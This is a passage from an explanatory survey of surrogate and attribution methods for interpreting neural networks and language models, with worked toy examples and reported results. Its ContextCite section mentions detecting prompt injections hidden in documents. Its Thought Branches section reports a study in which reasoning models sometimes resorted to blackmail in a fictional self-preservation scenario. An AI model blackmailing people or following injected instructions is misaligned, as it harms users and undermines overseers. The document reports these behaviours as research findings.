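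The smooth splits also make the tree harder to read. An input follows one path through an ordinary tree, but in the neural version an input close to a threshold partly follows both branches, so a single if-then path only approximates the calculation.

### Scoring a language model's answer

For language models, the units can be words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. The score is harder to choose because the output is text rather than a single class.

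The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it is after part of the prompt has gone. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. The probability of the answer is the product of these values:

p(answer) = p(token 1) · p(token 2) · … · p(last token)

This takes one run of the model per altered prompt, without generating new text. To explain one sentence of the answer, the researcher multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

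The product of the token probabilities becomes extremely small for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 0.00003. If deleting a document lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the product falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These two probabilities are almost equal, but their log-odds are −10.5 and −22.3. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adds that log-odds suit a linear surrogate better because they have no upper or lower limit. In the bird example, a linear fit to the log-odds still predicts the wrong probability for the full picture, but the value is 0.95 instead of an impossible 1.05.

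### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the documents that a language model receives along with a question. The method repeatedly deletes random sentences, half of them on average, records the log-odds of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula to the results with Lasso. Unlike LIME, it gives all altered prompts the same weight. The formula's coefficients form a heatmap over the sentences.

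In one example, the context has 98 sentences and the method uses 32 altered prompts, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would take 98. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. Lasso can succeed if most of the weights are close to zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that an answer usually depends on a few sentences.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on summaries and two kinds of question answering, with up to 1,000 examples of each, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or outperformed leaving out one sentence at a time, as well as methods based on gradients, attention or similarity of meaning. Its weights also predicted well how deleting random sets of sentences would change the answer's probability.

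The heatmap marks sentences that caused the answer, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, ContextCite should mark the misread sentence. A conventional citation method looks for sentences that support the answer, so it might find nothing.

This makes the method useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to control the model's answer. In tests with two kinds of injection, the method gave the injected text the highest weight more than 95 per cent of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B judge whether its own answers were correct, and it was more accurate when given only the highest-ranked sentences than when given the entire context.

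The linear formula has the same weakness here as in the bird example. If two articles state the same fact, either may be enough for the answer, and the formula divides the credit between them. Measuring how well the formula predicts the model's output on new random deletions can reveal the problem. Computing the attributions with a smaller language model saves computing time, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that they were less faithful to the larger model.

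### Surrogates with interactions

Some phrases have a meaning that their separate words don't. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one weight per word gave positive weights to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX found that the two words matter as a pair.

SPEX writes the score as a sum of terms, one for each group of words that matters. A term adds its coefficient if an even number of words in the group are visible, and subtracts it if the number is odd. The bird example needs five terms:

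| Group | Either half is enough | Both halves are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the average) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Head | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Body | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Water | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Head and body | −0.15 | +0.15 |

With these terms, the surrogate matches every score, and the sign of the last one distinguishes the two rules.

An input with 100 words has 2^100 possible groups, so SPEX assumes only a few matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each important group leaves a recognisable pattern in the scores, and the algorithm decodes these patterns to find the important groups without trying every one.

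Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per input. For long inputs, SPEX reproduced the outputs up to about 20 per cent better than methods with one weight per unit. In a question about 128 sentences, SPEX's most important group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Another example is a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. In the SPEX analysis, both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too closely. Rewriting the question with a different vehicle and a different mechanism would test that explanation.

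The cost is high. According to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 units. ProxySPEX reduces this by about a factor of ten. It relies on the observation that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones, and works as follows:

1. Hide random sets of units and record the model's scores.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees on them. This is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
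3. Convert the trees into terms like those of SPEX and keep the largest, about 200 in the tests.
4. Refit the coefficients to the recorded scores if this improves the predictions.

Trees suit the task because they add one unit at a time, so they find a large group through its smaller parts. Across four data sets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear formula fitted with Lasso. It also kept improving as the number of runs grew, after the linear formula had stopped. Long inputs still need many runs. A 300-word review takes about 20,000 at the largest setting tested.

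Butler and colleagues also cite results in which SHAP had a negative R², meaning that it predicted worse than a constant. This may be partly because the test uses masks that hide about half of the input, whereas Shapley values have to match the model's output on the full input and the fully hidden input. The bird example shows how matching those two outputs can worsen the fit in between.

A formula with 200 terms is also hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words. It also questions the comparison with sentences that people had marked, because those annotations are a plain list with no information about interactions.

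### Exact interaction formulas

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use a formula whose terms count only when every word in a group is visible. In this form, the bird example is 0.10 + 0.60·H + 0.60·B − 0.60·H·B + 0.20·W. The coefficient of a group S is

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

where S′ runs over all subsets of S, the bars denote the number of words, and v is the score with only those words visible.

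The formula has one coefficient for each mask, so it could match any list of scores. Its match with the model on every mask is therefore weak evidence that the model uses these groups. Better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of the terms reproduced the outputs closely. The method also requires running the model on every combination of words, which takes 8,192 runs for one example question with 13 words, counting the answer options.

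Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt around such questions, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the important terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model's answer stayed the same. The term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", for example, went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden instability in the model, but the formula probably contributes to the instability too. The coefficient for a group of four words adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if each score shifts a little at random, the coefficient typically shifts four times as much. Qin and colleagues also found that larger groups were less stable, as one would expect if the formula amplifies small changes. Kang and colleagues chose the even-or-odd form partly because it doesn't amplify noise in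 this way. Whatever causes the instability, a list of interactions for one wording may not hold for another.

### When the model returns only text

Some commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of an answer's tokens. A researcher can still delete part of the prompt, generate a new answer and measure how much of the original answer remains. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIME in this way, using up to 1,000 calls per prompt.

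Their own method makes 20,000 calls up front and then explains new prompts without any more. It first trains a surrogate to assign a value, called energy, that is low for real pairs of prompts and answers and high for mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the answer. Once it has explained 20 prompts, the method has used no more calls than LIME would for the same prompts.

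Rezaee and colleagues tested it on short biographies that a model wrote from a list of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts and used another network to rate, from 0 to 1, whether the new text still implied the original sentence. They then repeated this without the selected facts and subtracted the second rating from the first:

| Who or what selected the facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
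|---|---|---|
| Adapted LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Chance | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did better on both models, by a much wider margin when the rating used similarity of meaning or token probabilities. Gemma's own selection did best for its biographies. The energy-based method is therefore useful mainly for reducing calls when many prompts are similar. It also learns which sentences usually go together and doesn't test what the model used for a particular answer. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal.

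The methods for prompts differ in what they return as well as in cost:

| Method | Runs or calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 per answer in the tests | Heatmap over sentences |
| Adapted LIME | Up to 1,000 per prompt | Heatmap over sentences |
| Energy-based method | 20,000 once | Heatmap over sentences |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth of SPEX | Model of interactions |
| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 units | Model of interactions |
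| Exact formula | 8,192 for 13 words | Model of interactions |

ContextCite and LIME also produce a formula that predicts the effect of new deletions, but it has no interaction terms. The heatmap is enough for a user who wants to know which document to check, but finding out whether two documents are redundant requires at least one term for the pair.

### Resampling a reasoning step

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Deleting a sentence from the finished chain is a poor test of its importance, because later sentences may already contain its consequences. If a model writes "convert the number to decimal" and then does so, deleting that sentence leaves the decimal number in the chain.

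Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead discard the chosen sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that include the original sentence. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. Resampling therefore accounts for changes in the model's later reasoning, which deletion holds fixed.

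One study examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. In one problem, the model has to find the number of binary digits in the hexadecimal number 66666. It first counts four digits for each 6, which would give the wrong answer, 20. In the thirteenth sentence, it switches to converting the number step by step, which leads to the correct answer, 19. In resampling, accuracy rises sharply at that sentence.

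An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The test misses this turning point because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. Across all the problems, calculations looked most important when answers were forced, while resampling gave more importance to planning and to going back over earlier steps.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average chain had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would require 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle cases where several routes lead to the same answer, which is the problem in the toy bird example.

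A model may also repeat an idea after a researcher removes it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears, then measures the effect on the result. It tested this method on a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

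This is evidence against treating a stated motive as the cause. But continuations in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the idea's effect.

Inserting text written by a researcher causes a problem similar to an unnatural fill in a photograph. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern, the models often ignored them, and the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

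Influence can also be spread across a whole chain of thought. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that "a professor" favoured a wrong answer. They selected chains that led to this answer without mentioning the hint, and copied their opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. A heatmap that scored each sentence separately would show only weak values here, although together the sentences change the answer.

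## Replacing the whole network with a model people can read

A global surrogate imitates the network across a whole data set, so one tree or formula covers every prediction, whereas LIME fits a new formula for every input it explains. The surrogate's queries are also a one-time expense. At Clarifai's price, labelling 10,000 inputs costs $32, the same as making ten heatmaps with 1,000 queries each.

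### The procedure

Distilling a network into a readable model takes six steps:

1. Choose the inputs to query, such as the network's training data, new unlabelled data or artificial inputs.
2. Run the network on them and record either its labels (hard labels) or its full probabilities or logits.
3. Choose the form of the surrogate and limit its size.
4. Train the surrogate on the recorded outputs.
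5. Compare it with the network on held-out inputs, which played no part in the training.
6. Read the result.

*ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, carries out the first four steps in five lines of code. The code trains a small network, records the labels the network predicts for its training data, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those labels. The tree has at most eight leaves, the end points that hold its predictions.

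The choice of inputs limits which rules the surrogate can find. Suppose that in every photograph the toy bird is either fully visible or absent, with or without water. A tree with the single question "head visible?" then predicts 0.80 or 0.20 and has an R² of 0.90. It is wrong about a bird whose head is behind a reed, because none of the inputs showed such a bird. To find the "or" between head and body, the user needs inputs in which each appears without the other. If the user makes these by covering parts of photographs, the surrogate also depends on what fills the covered areas.

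Hard labels lose information that probabilities keep. In the Anchors example, the water adds 0.20 to the probability but never changes the label at the 0.50 threshold, so a surrogate trained on labels can match every one of them without using the water.

For the choice of size, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives an objective like LIME's, with a weight λ that sets how much the user cares about simplicity. In effect, the surrogate should minimise

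mismatch with the network + λ · complexity

For the bird example, with all eight combinations, a tree improves as follows:

| Leaves | Newest question | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.00 |
| 2 | Head visible? | 0.29 |
| 3 | If not, body visible? | 0.87 |
| 4 | Water visible? (head visible) | 0.94 |
| 5 | Water visible? (only body visible) | 0.97 |
| 6 | Water visible? (no bird visible) | 1.00 |

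If the mismatch is 1 − R² and the complexity is the number of leaves, any λ between about 0.07 and 0.43 selects a tree with three leaves. That tree predicts 0.80 if the head is visible, 0.80 if only the body is visible, and 0.20 otherwise. It shows that either the head or the body is enough for a high score, which no list of importance scores can express. The linear formula from the section on LIME has three weights and reaches an R² of only 0.71. If the classifier needed both the head and the body, the tree would predict a low score whenever the head is hidden.

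The tree could start with the body instead of the head and have the same R², so its first question doesn't show that the head matters more.

### Decision trees

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split leaves fewer examples for the next. TREPAN can generate as many examples as it needs by drawing random inputs that satisfy all the conditions above a split and labeling them with the network. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for every split.

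TREPAN next splits the leaf with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach the leaf · (1 − agreement with the network there)

Suppose it has split the toy bird's labels by whether the head is visible. The leaf for a visible head agrees with the network, so its value is 0. Half the inputs have a hidden head, and the network labels half of those "bird", so that leaf's value is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and it is split next.

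A single split can also test whether at least m of n conditions hold. For the toy bird, "at least 1 of head and body" expresses the "or" in one split, and "at least 2" would require both.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, had learned directly from the data:

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network |
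|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 splits and the C4.5 tree had 155. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

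One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature separately, subject only to the conditions in the tree. Its queries can therefore include combinations that never occur, like the reeds without a lake in the section on Shapley values, so part of the tree may describe how the network behaves on impossible inputs.

Trees are still widely used as global surrogates, according to *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025). Most algorithms choose one split at a time because finding the best tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. But exact algorithms have become more practical. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that leading solvers for one common class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better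 hardware. An exact search helps users tell whether a surrogate matches the network poorly because the algorithm missed a better tree or because no tree of that size fits well. If even the best ten-leaf tree disagrees with the network on the training queries, the user needs a larger tree or another kind of model.

### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced yes-or-no questions with gradual ones. At each split, the probability of going right is

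p = σ(β · (w·x + b))

where x is the list of pixel values, w is a learned filter with one weight per pixel, b is an offset, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Because every step is gradual, gradient descent can adjust all the splits and leaves together. An extra penalty keeps a split from sending nearly everything to one side.

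On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 per cent accuracy when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 per cent when trained on a combination of the true labels and a network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21 per cent.

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network in use, and they report its accuracy rather than its agreement with the network. Their figures still set a lower limit on agreement. The tree was wrong on 3.24 per cent of the test digits and the network on 0.79 per cent, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 95.97 per cent. Results were weaker on a dataset of measurements of printed letters, where distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the group of networks that supplied its training targets reached 95.9 per cent.

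The explanation of one digit is the eight filters on its path. One filter separates 3 from 8 by looking for ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. In a tree trained on positions from the game Connect Four, the first filter separated games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. A heatmap of one position wouldn't show this distinction. The filters are readable because a given pixel or square has much the same role in every input, which is rarely true of photographs.

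Soft splits are still used in local surrogates, such as the neural trees of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos. When the researchers made the network more complex, the linear surrogate lost fidelity fastest, while the neural tree kept a high R².

### Additive curves

Some relationships suit a curve better than a series of splits. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained surrogates of the form

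h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

where each h is a curve for one feature of a table. Training adjusts the curves to minimise the average squared difference between this sum and the network's output. For classifiers, that output is the logit. Tan and colleagues built the curves either from many small trees or from splines, which are smoothly joined pieces of simple curves, and the two versions gave similar results.

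An importance score gives one number for a feature, while a curve shows the feature's contribution at every value, so readers can check whether the prediction moves in the expected direction. In a credit data set, lenders expected the prediction to rise steadily with some features and fall steadily with others. The curves for a neural network matched these expectations for 15 of 16 features. The exception was the number of months since a person had last opened a credit account, where the prediction rose instead of falling. When Tan and colleagues varied this feature in the network's own inputs, the prediction rose for 70 per cent of the people. The curve was correct on average but did not show that the other 30 per cent differed.

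They also planted a known effect in data on bicycle rentals by adding 1 to the target whenever the humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump in that range. This is good evidence that the curves can recover what a network has learned, at least for an effect that involves a single feature.

Interactions between features are harder for an additive surrogate to capture. If the network multiplies two features, x₁·x₂, and x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the positive and negative effects of x₂ cancel. In a test, the curve for x₂ looked the same with or without such a term. For bicycle rentals, the additive surrogate's error on the true targets was 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the surrogate's error to 0.60. One of these pairs was the time of day and the type of day, because rentals peak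 at commuting hours on working days and around midday at weekends. Each pair needs a surface or a set of curves, so the surrogate becomes harder to read with each added pair.

In the bird example, every part is either visible or hidden, so each curve has only two points. The additive surrogate is then the linear formula that LIME gives with equal weights.

Partial dependence produces a related curve without a surrogate. It sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for a series of values. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends such curves as a readable summary when only a complicated surrogate is accurate enough. On loan data, Tan and colleagues found that distilled curves matched the network better, with an error of about 1.7, compared with 3.85 for partial dependence and 4.83 for averaged SHAP values.

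### A formula in each leaf

A model-based tree combines splits with formulas. It divides the inputs into regions and fits a simple formula, usually linear, in each. For the toy bird, two leaves reproduce all eight scores:

- Head visible: 0.70 + 0.20·W
- Head hidden: 0.10 + 0.60·B + 0.20·W

An ordinary tree needs six leaves for this.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, four algorithms for building model-based trees, on simulated data with known rules. In one rule, the effect of a feature x₂ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether a third feature was above its average. The slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16 in the four groups. A single additive curve would show the average slope, 4, and hide the negative effect in one group.

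When they copied a boosted-tree model trained on these data, SLIM and GUIDE always produced trees with four leaves. MOB and CTree often split on x₂ itself and produced many more leaves. This is partly because SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the one that reduces the error most, whereas MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to select a feature.

Splits work less well when an effect changes gradually. For a smooth interaction between two numerical features, trees with about two leaves reached an R² of 0.96, and those that reached 0.99 had about 11 to 14 leaves on average. MOB and CTree were more stable for this interaction. At one setting, the SLIM trees ranged from 2 to 14 leaves over 100 repetitions, so a single tree may reflect the sample as much as the model. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups. For smooth interactions, they recommend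 MOB or CTree and a comparison with additive curves. None of the models they copied was a neural network.

### Automata for sequences

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, which serves as its memory. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, turned such networks into finite-state automata:

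1. Run the network on validation sequences and record the hidden state after every item.
2. Sort the hidden states into k clusters of similar ones. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each state and each possible item, count which state follows, and draw an arrow to the most frequent one.
4. Mark a state as "accepting" if the network classifies the centre of its cluster as positive.

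The method requires access to the hidden states. Its result can show what the network stores from earlier inputs. If a network read the names of the toy bird's visible parts in turn, two states would be enough, "no bird yet" and "bird seen". The words "head" and "body" would lead to "bird seen", and "water" would leave the state unchanged. A heatmap would score each word but wouldn't show that "body" no longer matters after "head".

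Hou and Zhou tested sequences of zeros and ones. One task was to recognise 0110 among all sequences of length four, and the other was to detect three zeros in a row in sequences of 5 to 20 digits. They counted how many clusters the automaton needed, averaging over five networks of each type. The types differ in their number of gates, components that control what the memory keeps:

| Network | Gates | Clusters to recognise 0110 perfectly | Clusters to detect 000 with 70% accuracy |
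|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal gated unit | 1 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0 | 11.0 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 2 | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 3 | 14.6 | 31.8 |

Three of the five GRU networks never reached 70 per cent with up to 200 clusters, and the average counts each of these as 201 clusters.

On the second task, the automata fall short of a perfect solution that needs only four states. Three of them record whether the current run of zeros is none, one or two digits long, and the fourth records that three in a row have been found. If the digits are fair coin tosses and all lengths are equally likely, always answering "yes" is right about 57 per cent of the time, so the automata's 70 per cent is a modest result. Some of the shortfall comes from the networks, which did not learn the task perfectly either. Dropping the less frequent arrows also loses information, as Hou and Zhou acknowledge.

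They then applied the method to networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tried between 2 and 20 clusters, and 2 worked best. The words leading to the accepting state were mainly positive, and those leading to the other state were mainly negative. With two clusters, the automaton can store little more than whether the review so far is positive or negative. It also has no arrow for a word that never appeared in the 200 reviews used to build it.

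Hou and Zhou suggest that an automaton could replace the network it approximates in safety-critical uses. The evidence is thin, because their automata were usually less accurate than the networks, although they matched the networks' outputs better than they matched the true answers.

### A power-grid controller

When a surrogate replaces a control policy, each of its actions affects which situation comes next, so a small mistake can lead it into states that its training data never covered, where it makes more mistakes. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on this effect. If the surrogate errs in a share ε of the states that the original policy visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the original's by as much as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add 0.1 to the loss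 on average, but the bound allows 10.

The VIPER algorithm reduces this drift by letting the tree choose actions, recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and adding these examples to the training data. Li and colleagues object that some of these states may never occur when the network acts, yet they still influence the tree. Their alternative uses only recorded data and penalises a wrong action by the amount of future reward it loses, so training prioritises the decisions with serious consequences.

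*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, University of Latvia, June 2026) distills a controller for a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. The controller chooses one of 219 possible actions every five minutes. It can relieve an overloaded line by reconnecting equipment within a substation, which redirects the current.

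The original policy was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. To train the surrogates, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit, because calm states would otherwise have dominated the data. For each state they recorded three actions drawn at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different targets.

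They trained a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees:

| | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 leaves, depth 18 | 100 trees, 190,628 nodes |
| Matches the network's first choice | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Within the network's top three | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Within the network's top five | 99.9% | 94.7% |

The forest is more flexible than the smaller tree but agreed with the network less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the contradictory targets interfered with the forest's training, while the tree learned only the most common choices.

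The high top-three figure is less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that picks between a few common actions will often land in the top three. Two of the 219 actions dominated the data, one chosen about 2,700 times and the other about 1,540. The study doesn't report how often a rule that always chose the most common action would match the network, so it's unclear how much more than that the tree had learned.

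Dmitruka and Freivalds also let each controller run the grid in 100 new simulated episodes of up to three weeks:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived (maximum 6,048) | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,822 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

Both surrogates outperformed the network they copied. One likely reason is that the network was not fully trained and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the surrogates always choose the same action in the same state. Having the network take its most probable action at every step would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness. The focus on stressed states may also have helped.

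The tree and the forest kept the grid running for almost the same total number of steps, 472,802 and 472,804, even though their agreement with the network differed by 15 percentage points. Agreement on recorded states was therefore a poor predictor of how well a surrogate ran the grid.

According to the paper's abstract, the surrogates need only a fraction of the network's computation. The reported times don't show this, because they include the time spent on the simulation. They work out to about 3.0 milliseconds per step for the tree and 3.1 for both the network and the forest.

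The tree's first splits concern connections, such as which busbar (a shared conductor in a substation) a piece of equipment is attached to. Engineers can read these splits as switching rules. To compare the controllers, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input and measured the effect on each controller. The network depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree and the forest depended most on the connections. The surrogates made choices similar to the network's while relying mainly on different inputs, so close agreement doesn't show that two models work the same way.

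The difference could matter in operation, because the same connections can occur with very different loads. In one episode the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent above its limit. In another, all the controllers failed at about the same time. Dmitruka and Freivalds, who tested only one small grid, regard the tree as a candidate for advising operators, with separate safety checks on its actions.

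### Image and text networks need named concepts

The inputs in the grid study already had names, such as the load on line 11. The inputs in a photograph are pixel values, and a reader learns nothing from a tree that tests whether pixel 20,113 is brighter than 0.4. The bird example avoids this problem only because its definition supplies the head, body and water. For a real photograph, someone must first turn the pixels into such concepts.

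*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as something that people can describe in ordinary language and use to label an input or part of one. A concept may be an object, a part such as a head, a material, a texture such as "striped", or a property of the whole scene such as "rainy".

With labelled examples, a researcher can test whether a network represents a concept internally. The usual method trains a linear formula on the activations a of one layer:

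the concept is present if w·a + b > 0

The list of weights w is the concept vector. If the formula predicts the labels well on new images, the layer contains information about the concept, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information for its output. Labelling also takes work, and the method finds only the concepts that someone thought to label.

An algorithm can search for concepts without labels. ACE, a method from 2019, cuts photographs into superpixels, records the network's activations for each, and groups superpixels with similar activations. A person then looks at a group and names what it shows, such as feathers or ripples, though some groups may have no obvious name. A third approach, the concept bottleneck model, trains a new network with a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept. This makes the concepts available from the start but doesn't explain an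 existing network.

Once concepts exist, a surrogate can describe how they are related. Ras and colleagues describe several older methods that do this:

- A tree over object parts puts patterns common to many images near the top and more specific ones near the bottom. It also shows how much each part contributed to a prediction.
- A part graph has a node for each part that a convolutional network detects. Lines connect parts that appear together or lie next to each other, so the graph can state that a head belongs beside a body.
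- A causal model extracts concepts from the network's internal layers and links them to the inputs and the output. It can then estimate which concepts matter for a result. People have to supply the names.

A vocabulary is often too long to use as a readable set of inputs. The film-review automaton has an arrow for every word in the vocabulary, and it becomes readable only when people notice that the arrows sort the words by sentiment. Ras and colleagues also describe a rule-based copy of an LSTM. It scores each word's contribution, collects short phrases with high scores, and classifies new texts by the phrases they contain. Unlike a heatmap, which marks such a phrase in one review, a rule assigns the phrase the same effect in every review. As Vidal and Ferry note, optimisation methods can now also train rule lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules.

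A more recent method, *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), uses only queries to explain an image classifier and gets its concepts from other AI models. A model that handles both images and text names the things in a photograph, a second model outlines each one, and an inpainting model removes it. OCCAM takes the resulting fall in the classifier's score as the concept's contribution. It stores these results for many photographs in a graph that links classes, images and concepts, and a language model uses the graph to answer questions.

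In an example about macaws, removing "parrot" or "plumage" lowered the score sharply on average, while removing "beak" or "eye" had very little effect. This suggests that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the beak or eye. But OCCAM removes one concept at a time, so, like occlusion, it would also give the beak a low value if the plumage alone were enough to identify the bird. The graph also makes no predictions, so a user who wants a surrogate could train a tree on the recorded concepts and scores, preferably with photographs in which several concepts are missing at once.

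A surrogate cannot include a concept that is missing from its inputs. If the inputs omit the toy bird's body, the best tree uses only the head and the water and has an R² of 0.42. When the head is hidden, this tree predicts 0.60 with water and 0.40 without, and each prediction is off by 0.30.

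## Testing whether a surrogate explains the network

A close match between a surrogate's outputs and the network's can serve as evidence for three different claims:

- The surrogate gives the same outputs as the network on familiar inputs.
- It gives the same outputs on new kinds of input.
- It reaches those outputs in the same way.

Testing a surrogate on held-out data from the same source as its training data directly supports only the claim that it matches the network on familiar inputs. Even for these inputs, the result depends on the measure of fidelity.

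### Fidelity measures

Agreement is the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the network give the same label. It can be high for a useless surrogate. If a network answers "no" 95 per cent of the time, a surrogate that always says "no" has an agreement of 95 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each kept its own shares of "yes" and "no" but gave the answers at random. Here it is 1 · 0.95 + 0 · 0.05 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A perfect match has a kappa of 1.

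The toy bird classifier answers "bird" for six of its eight combinations if the threshold is 0.50. Two surrogates with equal agreement can then have different kappas:

| Surrogate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always "bird" | 75% | 0.00 |
| "Bird" if the head is visible | 75% | 0.50 |
| "Bird" if the head or the body is visible | 100% | 1.00 |

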